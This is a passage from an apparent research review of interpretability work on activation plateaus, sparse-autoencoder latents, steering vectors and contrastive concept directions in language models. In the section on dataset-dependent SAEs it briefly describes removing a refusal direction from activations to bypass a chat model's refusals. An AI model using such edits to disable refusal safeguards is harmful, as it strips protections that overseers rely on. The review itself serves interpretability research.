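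The experiment would need a control for closeness to the real activation, for the same reason that accurate reconstructions are weak evidence. One could assemble control vectors from other directions, such as those of an SAE with a randomly fixed decoder, and place them at the same distance from the real activation. The latents would pass the test only if vectors assembled from them had flatter plateaus than the control vectors. A simpler version would replace one latent, then two, then four, and compare how much the plateau shrinks with the effect of random changes of the same length. This would be close to Heimersheim and Mendel's original proposal.

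Another approach would be to repair an unlikely combination and see whether the plateau returns. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion residual-stream activations. It can make an altered activation resemble a real one by adding noise and then removing it. They pushed the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters along 500 SAE latents, then corrected them with the diffusion model. At the same level of fluency, the resulting text matched the latents' descriptions better than without this correction. This suggests that steering with latents sometimes fails because the push produces unrealistic activations, which fits the impossible-combinations explanation.

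The repair would have to keep most of the assembled latents. Otherwise, it might just replace the vector with a different, realistic one. One would also have to check the diffusion model's samples for plateaus. Luo and colleagues compare generated and real activations partly by the Fréchet distance, which uses only the mean and covariance of each set. Covariance-matched random activations would also score well on that measure, but Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateaus around them.

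Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments since. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, includes a short survey of plateau research that lists the 2024 test but no repetition of it. The 2025 plateau study moves between real activations, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturb activations along single directions and mixtures of two. The original result covers only the last token position at one layer of GPT-2 small.

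## What produces activation plateaus, July 2024 to October 2025

Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Giglemiani and colleagues, took the plateau around a real activation as a sign that the model corrects errors in the way the theory of computation in superposition requires. But plateaus might have more ordinary causes, in which case an activation assembled from latents could sit on one even if the latents match no features. The debate over what causes plateaus began in July 2024, in the comments on Heimersheim and Mendel's report.

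### Chan's objection and Heimersheim's reply

Lawrence Chan argued that the results follow from two facts that don't involve superposition. One is that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text, and correct behaviour changes little under many small variations of the input. The other is that the model encodes information along particular directions and reads it along those same directions.

Chan argued that plateaus follow from the first fact. In his example, a prompt contains five worked examples and then a test question. Different sets of worked examples lead to similar but not identical activations, and a model that answers correctly must make nearly the same prediction from all of these activations. Its predictions need not be equally steady around vectors that text never produces, which would explain why Heimersheim found no plateaus around covariance-matched random activations.

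The second fact explains why some directions are sensitive. A random push hardly changes any of the readings, but a push along a direction the model reads changes that reading by the full amount. Chan explained the apparent local optima in the same way. He saw the experiments mainly as a check that the technique works, and wanted to see it applied to SAE latents.

Heimersheim agreed that his results could not tell superposition from its absence. He had assumed superposition and was interested in error correction. But he replied that correct behaviour is only a reason to expect plateaus and doesn't explain how the model produces them. He considered three possibilities:

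- The probabilities change, but the model's answer stays the same because it had a large lead. Heimersheim thought this unlikely because the KL divergence would register the change.
- The late-layer activations change, but the final conversion from activations to probabilities hides this. To test this, he perturbed the twelfth and last layer of GPT-2 small instead of the second. The gap between real and random directions disappeared, so the conversion alone doesn't produce it.
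- The layers in between shrink the perturbation. Heimersheim favoured this explanation because the L2 distance between late-layer activations also stayed small at first.

He suggested that thresholds in the neurons might cause the shrinking. He thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind that superposition requires.

Heimersheim was right that Chan's two facts don't explain the shape of the curve. If a model only took dot products, a random perturbation would have a small effect proportional to its length. The response would rise gently from the start instead of staying flat and then climbing steeply, so something nonlinear must suppress small changes. But Chan's main point still holds, because any network that has learned to ignore small variations needs such a nonlinearity, with or without superposition.

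The late-layer check is also weaker than it seems. It measures the gap between two kinds of direction, and Lee and Heimersheim later found that this gap nearly vanished for directions computed without subtracting the base activation. Heimersheim did not report whether the plateau itself disappeared when he perturbed the last layer.

### A step that the KL divergence can create

Giglemiani and colleagues found that the plateau might persist even when no later layers could correct the change in activations. They changed GPT-2's activations linearly after the last layer, just before the model converts them into token scores, and the KL divergence still followed a step-like curve. They suspected that the logarithm in the KL divergence, or possibly the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, caused this shape.

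A case with two possible tokens shows how this happens. Suppose the first token's score starts 4 points above the second's, and the perturbation reduces this difference at a constant rate to −4. When the difference has completed a quarter of this change, the KL divergence is 0.07, only 2% of its final value of 3.9. Halfway through the change, it is 0.60, or 16%.

The L2 distance between late-layer activations avoids this problem because it involves no logarithm or softmax. It also makes the plateau look less flat. Giglemiani and colleagues found that this distance grew linearly before the sharp rise, with a slope that varied between perturbations. When they perturbed an activation towards another real activation, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for, on average, the first 30% of the way.

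The plateau is therefore a stretch where activations change slowly, and plots of the KL divergence make that change look even smaller than it is. This probably doesn't undermine the contrast Heimersheim and Mendel found between real and random starting points, since the KL divergence should flatten the start of both curves.

### Stable regions in OLMo and Qwen2

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used the L2 distance to look for plateaus in newer models, testing two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They could also see when plateaus appear during training, because OLMo's developers publish intermediate checkpoints.

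They recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two activations, and measured how far the result after the last layer had moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert_2$$

Here $F$ is the remaining layers, and $\alpha$ takes 50 values from 0 to 1. Dividing by $d(1)$ makes every curve end at 1, so a straight line has a slope of 1. A slope of 10, if sustained, would complete the change within a tenth of the path.

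This path subtracts the base activation. That was a flaw when Lee and Heimersheim compared different kinds of direction, but it matters less here because the question is what happens between two real activations.

Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. The typical curve was flat near both ends and steep in the middle, and the steep part was sharper in larger models. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were close to straight, and they became sharper during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter model.

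The untrained models also serve as a control for the method. A straight path between two equally long activations passes through shorter vectors, and if the activations are perpendicular, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so this shortening alone could give a step in the middle of the path a larger effect. But the untrained models rescale their activations too, and their curves had no jump.

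A typical curve could become sharper because the model develops more regions or because the boundaries between existing regions become narrower. Janiak and colleagues examined this by taking two-dimensional slices through three real activations and colouring each point by how similar its output was to the outputs of those three. Early in training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, solid patches appeared and their borders narrowed, and in some slices a patch seemed to split.

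These regions are much larger than the polytopes studied earlier. A polytope is a region in which no neuron switches on or off, so a ReLU network is exactly linear inside it. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of neurons in the last layer alone switched on or off between the start and end of a path that seemed to cross only one region boundary.

Janiak and colleagues reported similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the version of Gemma or on the method.

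### Do the regions follow meaning?

Janiak and colleagues suggest that prompts with similar meanings share a region. They compared three pairs of similar prompts with three pairs of dissimilar ones in Qwen2-0.5B. Moving from "a cloud of mist" to "a cloud of dust" produced a nearly straight curve, but moving from "the house at the end of the street was very" to "the house at the end of the street was in" produced a jump.

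The straight curves are weak evidence of a shared region. Because every curve is scaled to end at 1, a path within a very flat region looks the same as a path through a network with no plateaus. The unscaled distance $d(1)$ would distinguish the two cases, because it should be small if both prompts are in the same region.

In a larger comparison, pairs whose slope never exceeded 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs whose slope exceeded 10 had different ones. In one low-slope pair, a passage about Uncle Doc's house and another about Paulvitch hurrying back to his quarters had little in common except that both ended in a comma. After only one layer, the activation at the last token probably contains little information beyond that token and its position, so these regions may depend more on the token than on the meaning of the text.

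### Which parts of GPT-2 Large produce the plateau

In October 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim published a study of how plateaus form inside GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They moved the activation at the last token from one prompt to another, as Janiak and colleagues had, but along an arc, so that its length changed evenly between the two ends. At each step they measured how far a later activation $x$ was from the corresponding activations $A$ and $B$ of the two original prompts:

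$$\frac{\lVert x - A \rVert}{\lVert x - A \rVert + \lVert x - B \rVert}$$

The plateaus formed gradually, with each further layer flattening the two ends of the curve and sharpening the boundary between them. Making the change later in the model, which left fewer layers to cross, made the ends less flat and the boundary less sharp. Shinkle and Heimersheim also varied the starting layer while keeping the number of layers crossed constant. Early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones, but plateaus appeared even with a late starting layer.

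Shinkle and Heimersheim then tested the two parts of each layer separately: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, which transforms the activation at each token. They froze one part at a time throughout the model by replacing its outputs with their average over all the steps along the path. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention hardly changed the curves.

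Layer normalization (LayerNorm), the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each part, was another possible cause. A version of GPT-2 Large without it gave almost the same curves. This doesn't completely rule out LayerNorm, because other researchers had made that version by fine-tuning the ordinary model, whose MLPs had learned to work with rescaled inputs. In the ordinary model, activations also became shorter near the boundary, so rescaling magnified a given change more there.

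Shinkle and Heimersheim illustrate these results with example prompt pairs in a single model, so it is hard to know how general the results are. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), discussed below, supports the main conclusion, attributing similar behaviour in newer models mainly to their MLPs.

### How small effects compound over many layers

To find out what the MLPs were doing, Shinkle and Heimersheim computed their Jacobians. If an MLP converts an input $x$ into an output $m(x)$, its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives

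$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x_j}$$

A small change $\delta$ in the input then changes the output by approximately $J\delta$. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured the MLP's overall sensitivity across all input directions by taking the square root of the sum of each Jacobian's squared entries. This sensitivity was low near the two real activations and rose sharply at the boundary. Neurons also switched on or off most often per unit of distance at the boundary.

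Small effects in each layer can add up to a large one over many layers. If every layer shrinks a change by 10%, about 3% of it remains after 34 layers ($0.9^{34}$). After five layers, 59% remains, which would hardly look like a plateau. This is why experimenters see clearer plateaus when they perturb an early layer and measure at a late one.

The shrinking can't apply everywhere, because the difference between any two prompts would then also fall to 3%, and the model could no longer distinguish them. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) argues that, for transformers in general, if every layer pulled all activations together, the outputs would collapse and lose their information. A working model must therefore shrink some differences and preserve or enlarge others.

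A low Jacobian doesn't by itself mean that an MLP shrinks anything. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so if we leave attention aside, a change $\delta$ becomes

$$\delta' = (I + J)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $J$ is zero, the change passes through at full size. To shrink it, the MLP has to write something that points against it. The size of the Jacobian doesn't reveal whether this happens.

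A plateau could therefore come entirely from stretching at the boundary. Suppose each layer stretches the middle 5% of a path by 10% and leaves the rest unchanged. After 34 layers, the middle is about 25 times its original length and accounts for 57% of the total change. The relative distance would follow a curve with two gentle ends and a steep middle, even though no layer had removed any noise. Distinguishing stretching from noise removal requires measuring whether a perturbation near a real activation shrinks in absolute terms, or at least relative to the activation itself.

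### Layers that partly undo each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that some layers do counteract recent changes. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 models, neighbouring layers, but not those further apart, tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was absent from untrained OLMo models and appeared during pretraining. As with plateaus, it came mostly from the MLPs.

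The two layers' usual outputs might oppose each other by coincidence, so Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution. The next layer's opposition strengthened when they enlarged the contribution and weakened when they reduced it.

They also computed the Jacobian of whole layers and split it into directions that the layer counteracts and directions that it reinforces. If a layer responds to a push $\delta$ by adding $\lambda\delta$, then $(1+\lambda)\delta$ remains, so $\lambda = -1$ cancels the push completely. Where a layer opposed its predecessor, they examined the fifty directions in which the predecessor's contribution was largest, which together account for at least 15% of its variance. For these directions, $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the layer cancelled some of them and strengthened others by half. For other layers, most values were close to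 zero.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. For example, when a model processes "202" at the end of "1,808,202", an early layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, it complicates perturbation tests of SAE latents, because a latent could match a feature that the model wrote but have little effect once the next layer cancels it.

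This mechanism can't be the general cause of plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues found no evidence of it in GPT-2 or Phi, which both have plateaus. But it does show that trained layers can selectively remove particular directions from the residual stream, as error correction requires.

### Basins in newer models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) returned to the comparison between real and random activations, using Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle, keeping their length constant, and measured how fast the output changed. A basin is a stretch of the circle where the output changes more slowly than it does nearby.

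In a single layer, how fast the output changed did not distinguish real activations from covariance-matched random ones. Over several layers, a path between two real activations crossed a barrier where the output changed quickly, while a path between two random ones usually did not. Real pairs had a higher barrier than random pairs in 94 to 98% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Unlike in GPT-2 small, where random activations had no plateau, random activations here lie in a shared region of slow change. This is closer to the simple threshold theory, which predicts plateaus around random vectors as well. The theory still has difficulty explaining isotropic random vectors, which Finlayson and colleagues found tend to lie where the output changes fastest.

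Finlayson and colleagues also put random activations into Llama and followed them through later layers. Many layers shortened the random activations whose covariance matched that of real ones, though these layers usually lengthen real activations. Over further layers, the change in length approached the normal pattern. The researchers interpret this as the model moving the activations towards more natural regions.

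The shrinking is better evidence of active correction than the later return to normal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a layer's output is unlikely to point against the activation by chance. The return to normal could have a simpler cause, because every layer adds its own output to the stream and the random vector becomes a smaller part of the total even if nothing corrects it.

Finlayson and colleagues found that some basins correspond to recognisable concepts. In Llama, English, Chinese and Greek text fell into separate basins, and many tokens in replies that refused a request were separated from those in replies that accepted one. They then steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the size of each push so that the activation landed in the neighbouring basin. On web text, this left 6.6% of predicted tokens clearly non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed size. The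 improvement is modest, but it suggests the basins affect what the model does.

### Error correction, robustness or a data manifold

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim name two possible causes of activation plateaus other than error correction in superposition. The first is general learned robustness, meaning that training has made the model insensitive to small changes by whatever means. The second is that activations from real text might lie on a data manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the model might push activations back towards this surface when something moves them off it.

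| Explanation | Direction of the push | Number of layers crossed | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction in superposition | Plateau ends sooner along single features than along their mixtures | Sharper if several layers correct errors | No marked plateaus |
| General learned robustness | Plateau ends sooner towards activations that call for another prediction | No definite prediction, but gradual sharpening fits | No marked plateaus |
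| Return to a data manifold | Strong resistance off the surface, little along it | Sharper as each layer pulls the activation closer | No marked plateaus |

The evidence from untrained networks shows only that the architecture alone doesn't produce marked plateaus, so it doesn't favour any of the three. Nonaka points out that every continuous network, trained or not, has some region around each activation in which the output moves by less than a given amount. An explanation therefore has to account for the size and sharpness of plateaus, not just their existence. Nonaka also argues that it makes sense for the region to grow with the number of layers, but this doesn't follow from continuity. If each layer doubled all distances, the region would halve in width with every layer.

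The way a perturbation's effect changes with depth doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, although it is evidence against the most idealised form of error correction. The clean-up layer of Hänni and colleagues removes a small error completely in one step. GPT-2 Large reduces the relative effect of a perturbation gradually across its layers, so if those layers correct interference, each one does so only partially.

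Learned robustness has some support from networks that were not designed as models of superposition. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023) showed that very wide networks with random weights treat the input space highly symmetrically. Training them to classify breaks this symmetry and stretches the space near the boundaries between classes. Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary, so a language model might develop stable regions for the same reason. But robustness describes the result, as Heimersheim complained to Chan, and error correction could be one way a model achieves it.

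The manifold explanation fits the nearly straight curve from "mist" to "dust", because the network should not suppress a small move along the manifold. If mist and dust had separate features, each with a threshold, the curve should jump. But three hand-picked pairs in a small model are too few to decide between these explanations, and Janiak and colleagues saw less difference between similar and dissimilar pairs in the larger Qwen2 models.

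The explanations differ clearly only in their predictions about direction, and nearly all the experiments described here involved moving between whole activations or in random directions. A better test would compare single candidate features with mixtures of them, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did in June 2026. It should also use many base activations, because a curved surface runs in different directions at different places, while a feature's direction is supposed to be the same everywhere.

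Even a clear preference for single directions would not fully answer Chan. A model with 768 perpendicular features, one for each dimension, could respond sooner to single features than to mixtures because each feature has its own threshold, without any superposition. To show superposition, an experimenter would need to find more preferred directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

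## Concept directions compared with SAE latents, up to March 2026

While Heimersheim and others were perturbing GPT-2, other researchers found that the usual evidence for SAE latents was weaker than it looked. They varied factors such as the text and random seed used to train an SAE, which should make no difference if the SAE recovers the model's features. They also varied factors that should make a large difference, such as whether the language model had been trained. Their results made tests based on the model's own response more attractive, and in March 2026 one such test produced evidence against the latents.

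### The same model with different training text

A model's features can't depend on the text later used to train an SAE. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

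Kissane and colleagues then looked for the refusal direction in each SAE. The refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and removing it from the activations makes a model refuse less. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. Removing the chat latent's direction bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile SAE latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, and removing it worked less well.

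This was hard to predict from the standard scores. On chat text, the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE explained 81%. The choice of training text also mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat text using activations from the base model, before its chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile using the chat model's activations.

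Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are so rare in the Pile that an SAE gains little by devoting a latent to them. A much wider SAE might still have found the direction. If so, the two SAEs found different subsets of the model's features, and dataset dependence shows only that each subset is incomplete. Dataset dependence counts against latents being "real" in the strongest sense, that the model computes with each one as a unit, only where two SAEs divide the same information differently. That seems to be the case here, since one SAE uses a single latent where the other uses more than 32. But Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

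### The same text with different seeds

That chance can be large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

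The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and about 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each SAE had 131,000 latents. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

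The figures depend on how researchers build the SAE. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with more latents. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but few latents were close to that average. Most had a match in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group had a match in almost none.

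Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing unstable latents worsened its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for those being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capitals and punctuation.

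Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupy mostly the same subspace, even though the individual directions differ. The SAE may therefore find a real region of activation space and divide it up arbitrarily. But by their measure, this region has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole residual stream, so even a randomly chosen subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any vector.

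Seed dependence is direct evidence that the unstable latents are not "real" in the strongest sense, because the model's units can't depend on an SAE's seed. Stability is weaker evidence that a latent is real. A latent for "red square" may be stable because it is the most compact way to describe the data, whether or not the model uses it. The matching rule is also loose, since two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.7 share only about half their squared length. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an SAE can score well on functional tests without having reproducible latents.

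### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies that had no learned features, made by replacing the models' weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For each of 100 latents sampled per SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether marked tokens had activated the latent.

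In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received a new random embedding every time it occurred. The control scored close to chance, which shows that the test can produce low scores.

A likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zero strengths and the columns of $D$ are directions. After multiplication by any matrix $W$, it becomes

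$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is again a sparse combination of directions, namely the columns of $WD$. An SAE can find these directions even if $W$ is random. Experiments with small networks suggested that the nonlinear parts of a random network might even make the structure sparser.

One difference was that latents from later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

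This result shows that a latent can be "real" in the weakest sense without being real in the stronger ones. A latent for "Monday" in a random network describes something in the text, but no later layer has learned to use it. A perturbation test might be better at rejecting such latents, because untrained models lack marked plateaus, so no direction in them could stand out by leaving one early.

### SAEs with random directions

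In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a "soft-frozen" version, they also trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting value at or above 0.8. Most of their tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

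The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. When a single latent had to identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and on a test of causal editing they were 0.73 and 0.72. In the editing test, researchers swap some latents between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" and check whether the model changes its answer about the country but not its answer about the language. If nearly random directions can serve for precise edits, then a latent's usefulness for editing (the second sense of "real") does not show that the model computes with it (the third).

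"Nearly random" is a misleading description of the soft-frozen SAEs, which may have learned a good deal. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets each latent's direction turn by up to 37°. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, close to the 0.7 threshold used in the seed studies to count two latents as the same.

The fully frozen directions are a cleaner baseline, and they did worse on some measures. With one type of SAE, they explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained version. With another, they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained version. However, they could match the trained SAE at identifying concepts with a single latent. Learned directions thus have a modest causal advantage over random ones.

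Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. The features are packed very tightly in this setting. With random directions, the interference on an absent feature has a spread of about 0.45, more than in the example with 100 features in GPT-2 small, where a simple threshold already failed. A language model that has to compute with its features may not pack them so tightly. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the features could be recovered, and the other SAEs missed most of them while scoring well on reconstruction.

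Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves. The same could be said of most of these studies. They show that common scores can be high even when latents are not features, but they don't show how many latents are features.

### Searching for directions with large effects

One alternative is to begin with the model's response instead of with an SAE. In April 2024, Mack and Turner, in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), described a method known as MELBO. It adds the same vector $\theta$ to an early layer at every token and adjusts the vector by gradient ascent until a later layer changes as much as possible. In its simplest form, the method solves

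$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = R}\ \sum_t \big\lVert h_t(\theta) - h_t(0) \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $h_t(\theta)$ is the later layer's activation at token $t$. The length $R$ is fixed, because otherwise a longer vector would always win. The method needs no labels and can work with a single prompt. Different random starting points lead to different solutions, and researchers can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

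When the length $R$ is too small, the vector has no effect, and when it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most of the examples that Mack and Turner tried, an intermediate length gave fluent text with different content. When random vectors of the same length changed the answer at all, they usually just rephrased it. This fits the plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel reported three months later.

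Mack and Turner explained the results by proposing that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, later computations must be using its direction. They contrasted this principle with the sparsity objective of SAEs, which requires a large body of text and is biased towards concepts that are common in it.

Some of the vectors had clear and general effects. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. But when 32 vectors were trained on a request that a larger model refuses, most changed only the wording of the refusal. A large change in a later layer therefore does not guarantee a new behaviour.

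### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

Later in 2024, another researcher working with Turner reported a result that complicates the principle. The researcher started with a MELBO vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code, then searched for more vectors that produced the same average activation at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The researcher found 1,558, and most of the first 800 or so made the model write code.

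Perhaps the model has one "code" direction $d$, and each vector contains a little of it. Commenters on the report worked out how far this could go. If $c_i$ is the cosine between $d$ and the $i$-th of the perpendicular vectors, then

$$\sum_i c_i^2 \le 1$$

so 800 vectors can have a typical cosine of at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. The new vectors were about 20 long, while the original had a length of 7. A vector of length 20 with this cosine moves the activation by 0.7 along $d$. The original would do the same if its cosine with $d$ were only 0.1. The single direction is therefore possible as far as the geometry goes.

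A single direction doesn't explain the other results, though. Averaging the first 20 vectors preserves their average component along $d$, yet the average produced an ordinary refusal, and it produced code only when the researcher made it longer again. Testing random vectors of length 20 would be an easy further check. If a single direction were responsible, about one in eighteen of them should make the model write code, because that share would move the activation by more than 0.7 along $d$.

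Another commenter offered an explanation that needs no special direction. The layers between the added vector and layer 16 are nonlinear, so they can turn many perpendicular inputs into similar outputs. The commenter confirmed that the code vectors led to closely aligned activations at layer 16, while random vectors did not. This alignment is unsurprising because the search had selected vectors for it, but it shows that perpendicular directions can have the same effect.

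*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for directions that nobody had optimised to be alike. Different kinds of refusal had geometrically different directions, but steering along any of them increased the model's refusals to a similar degree.

So if pushing along a direction produces a behaviour, that direction need not be *the* feature for the behaviour, or a feature at all. The perturbation test's sensitivity criterion is stricter, because it measures how small a push can be and still have an effect. When the researcher shortened some of the new code vectors to the original's length of 7, they stopped working. The original vector would therefore still stand out in a perturbation test, unlike most of the 800. It may nevertheless be a combination of features, since optimising for the largest effect doesn't rule combinations out.

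### Pushing along known concepts

MELBO starts with directions to which the model is sensitive and tests whether they are meaningful. A research update published in March 2026 did the reverse, testing whether the model is sensitive to directions whose meaning is already known. Those directions could serve as the positive control that Lee and Heimersheim lacked in 2024.

The researchers used contrastive directions, each the difference between mean activations on two sets of prompts. For language, they wrote thirty prompts in English and the same thirty in Mandarin. They did the same for Python and Haskell code, and for male and female versions of a text. Such directions are good candidates for how a model represents a concept. For example, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that probes trained directly on the residual stream outperformed SAE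 latents at detecting whether a question is answerable.

The researchers took ten new prompts from one side of the contrast, such as English prompts to be pushed towards Mandarin, and rotated the last token's activation without changing its length. They then measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. They did this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, starting at the earliest layer for which they had SAEs, which was layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen.

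| Direction | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean activation on one set of thirty prompts minus the mean on the matching set |
| SAE latent | Decoder directions of ten of the latents most active on the prompt |
| SAE latent, first variant | Latents drawn at random from the whole SAE |
| SAE latent, second variant | Latents most active on the opposite side, such as Mandarin latents for an English prompt |
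| Random | Difference between the activations of two random web texts |

The random directions correspond to Lee and Heimersheim's real mixtures, which makes them a demanding baseline.

In every combination the researchers showed, the response began at a much smaller angle for the contrastive direction than for random directions. SAE latents mostly behaved like random directions, however the researchers chose the latents. This held for all three concepts in Gemma and for the language direction in Llama and Qwen.

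The researchers then varied the method in Gemma, using the language direction. The contrastive direction still stood out when they added a vector instead of rotating, or measured KL divergence or cosine distance instead of L2 distance. Starting at layer 8 made the plateaus less marked, as expected with fewer layers left, but the gap remained. One of the researchers later commented that a rotation of about 20° in Qwen made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. The output and the late-layer activations began to change at about the same angle.

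The researchers saw their main contribution as showing that perturbing activations along candidate features can produce a different kind of response than perturbing them along other directions. They also called the result for SAE latents "evidence against SAEs finding the true computational features of a model". This second claim needs more assumptions than the first, which is well supported in the cases tested.

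### Does an early response mean a single feature?

A difference of means includes everything that differs systematically between the two sets of prompts. English and Mandarin prompts, for example, differ in script, vocabulary, word order and tokenization, and the model may have separate features for each of these. A contrastive direction may therefore combine several features, but the inference to SAEs depends on these directions responding early because they are features themselves.

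Under the simplest threshold theory, where each feature has its own threshold, a push along a mixture of features has to be longer to produce a response than a push along a single feature. If nine perpendicular features each have a threshold of 0.5, a push along their equal mixture has to be 1.5 long, compared with 0.5 along any one of them. The language direction responds early, so either it is close to a single feature or its early response comes from something other than separate thresholds.

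A later layer may add the features up. Suppose a neuron responds when the sum of nine feature strengths exceeds 1.5. A push along one feature must be 1.5 long, but a push along the equal mixture need only be 0.5 long, because it raises all nine at once. The sum could reasonably be called a feature in its own right, because the model uses it as a unit. The nine latents would still be features too, even though a push along any one of them must be three times as long to get a response.

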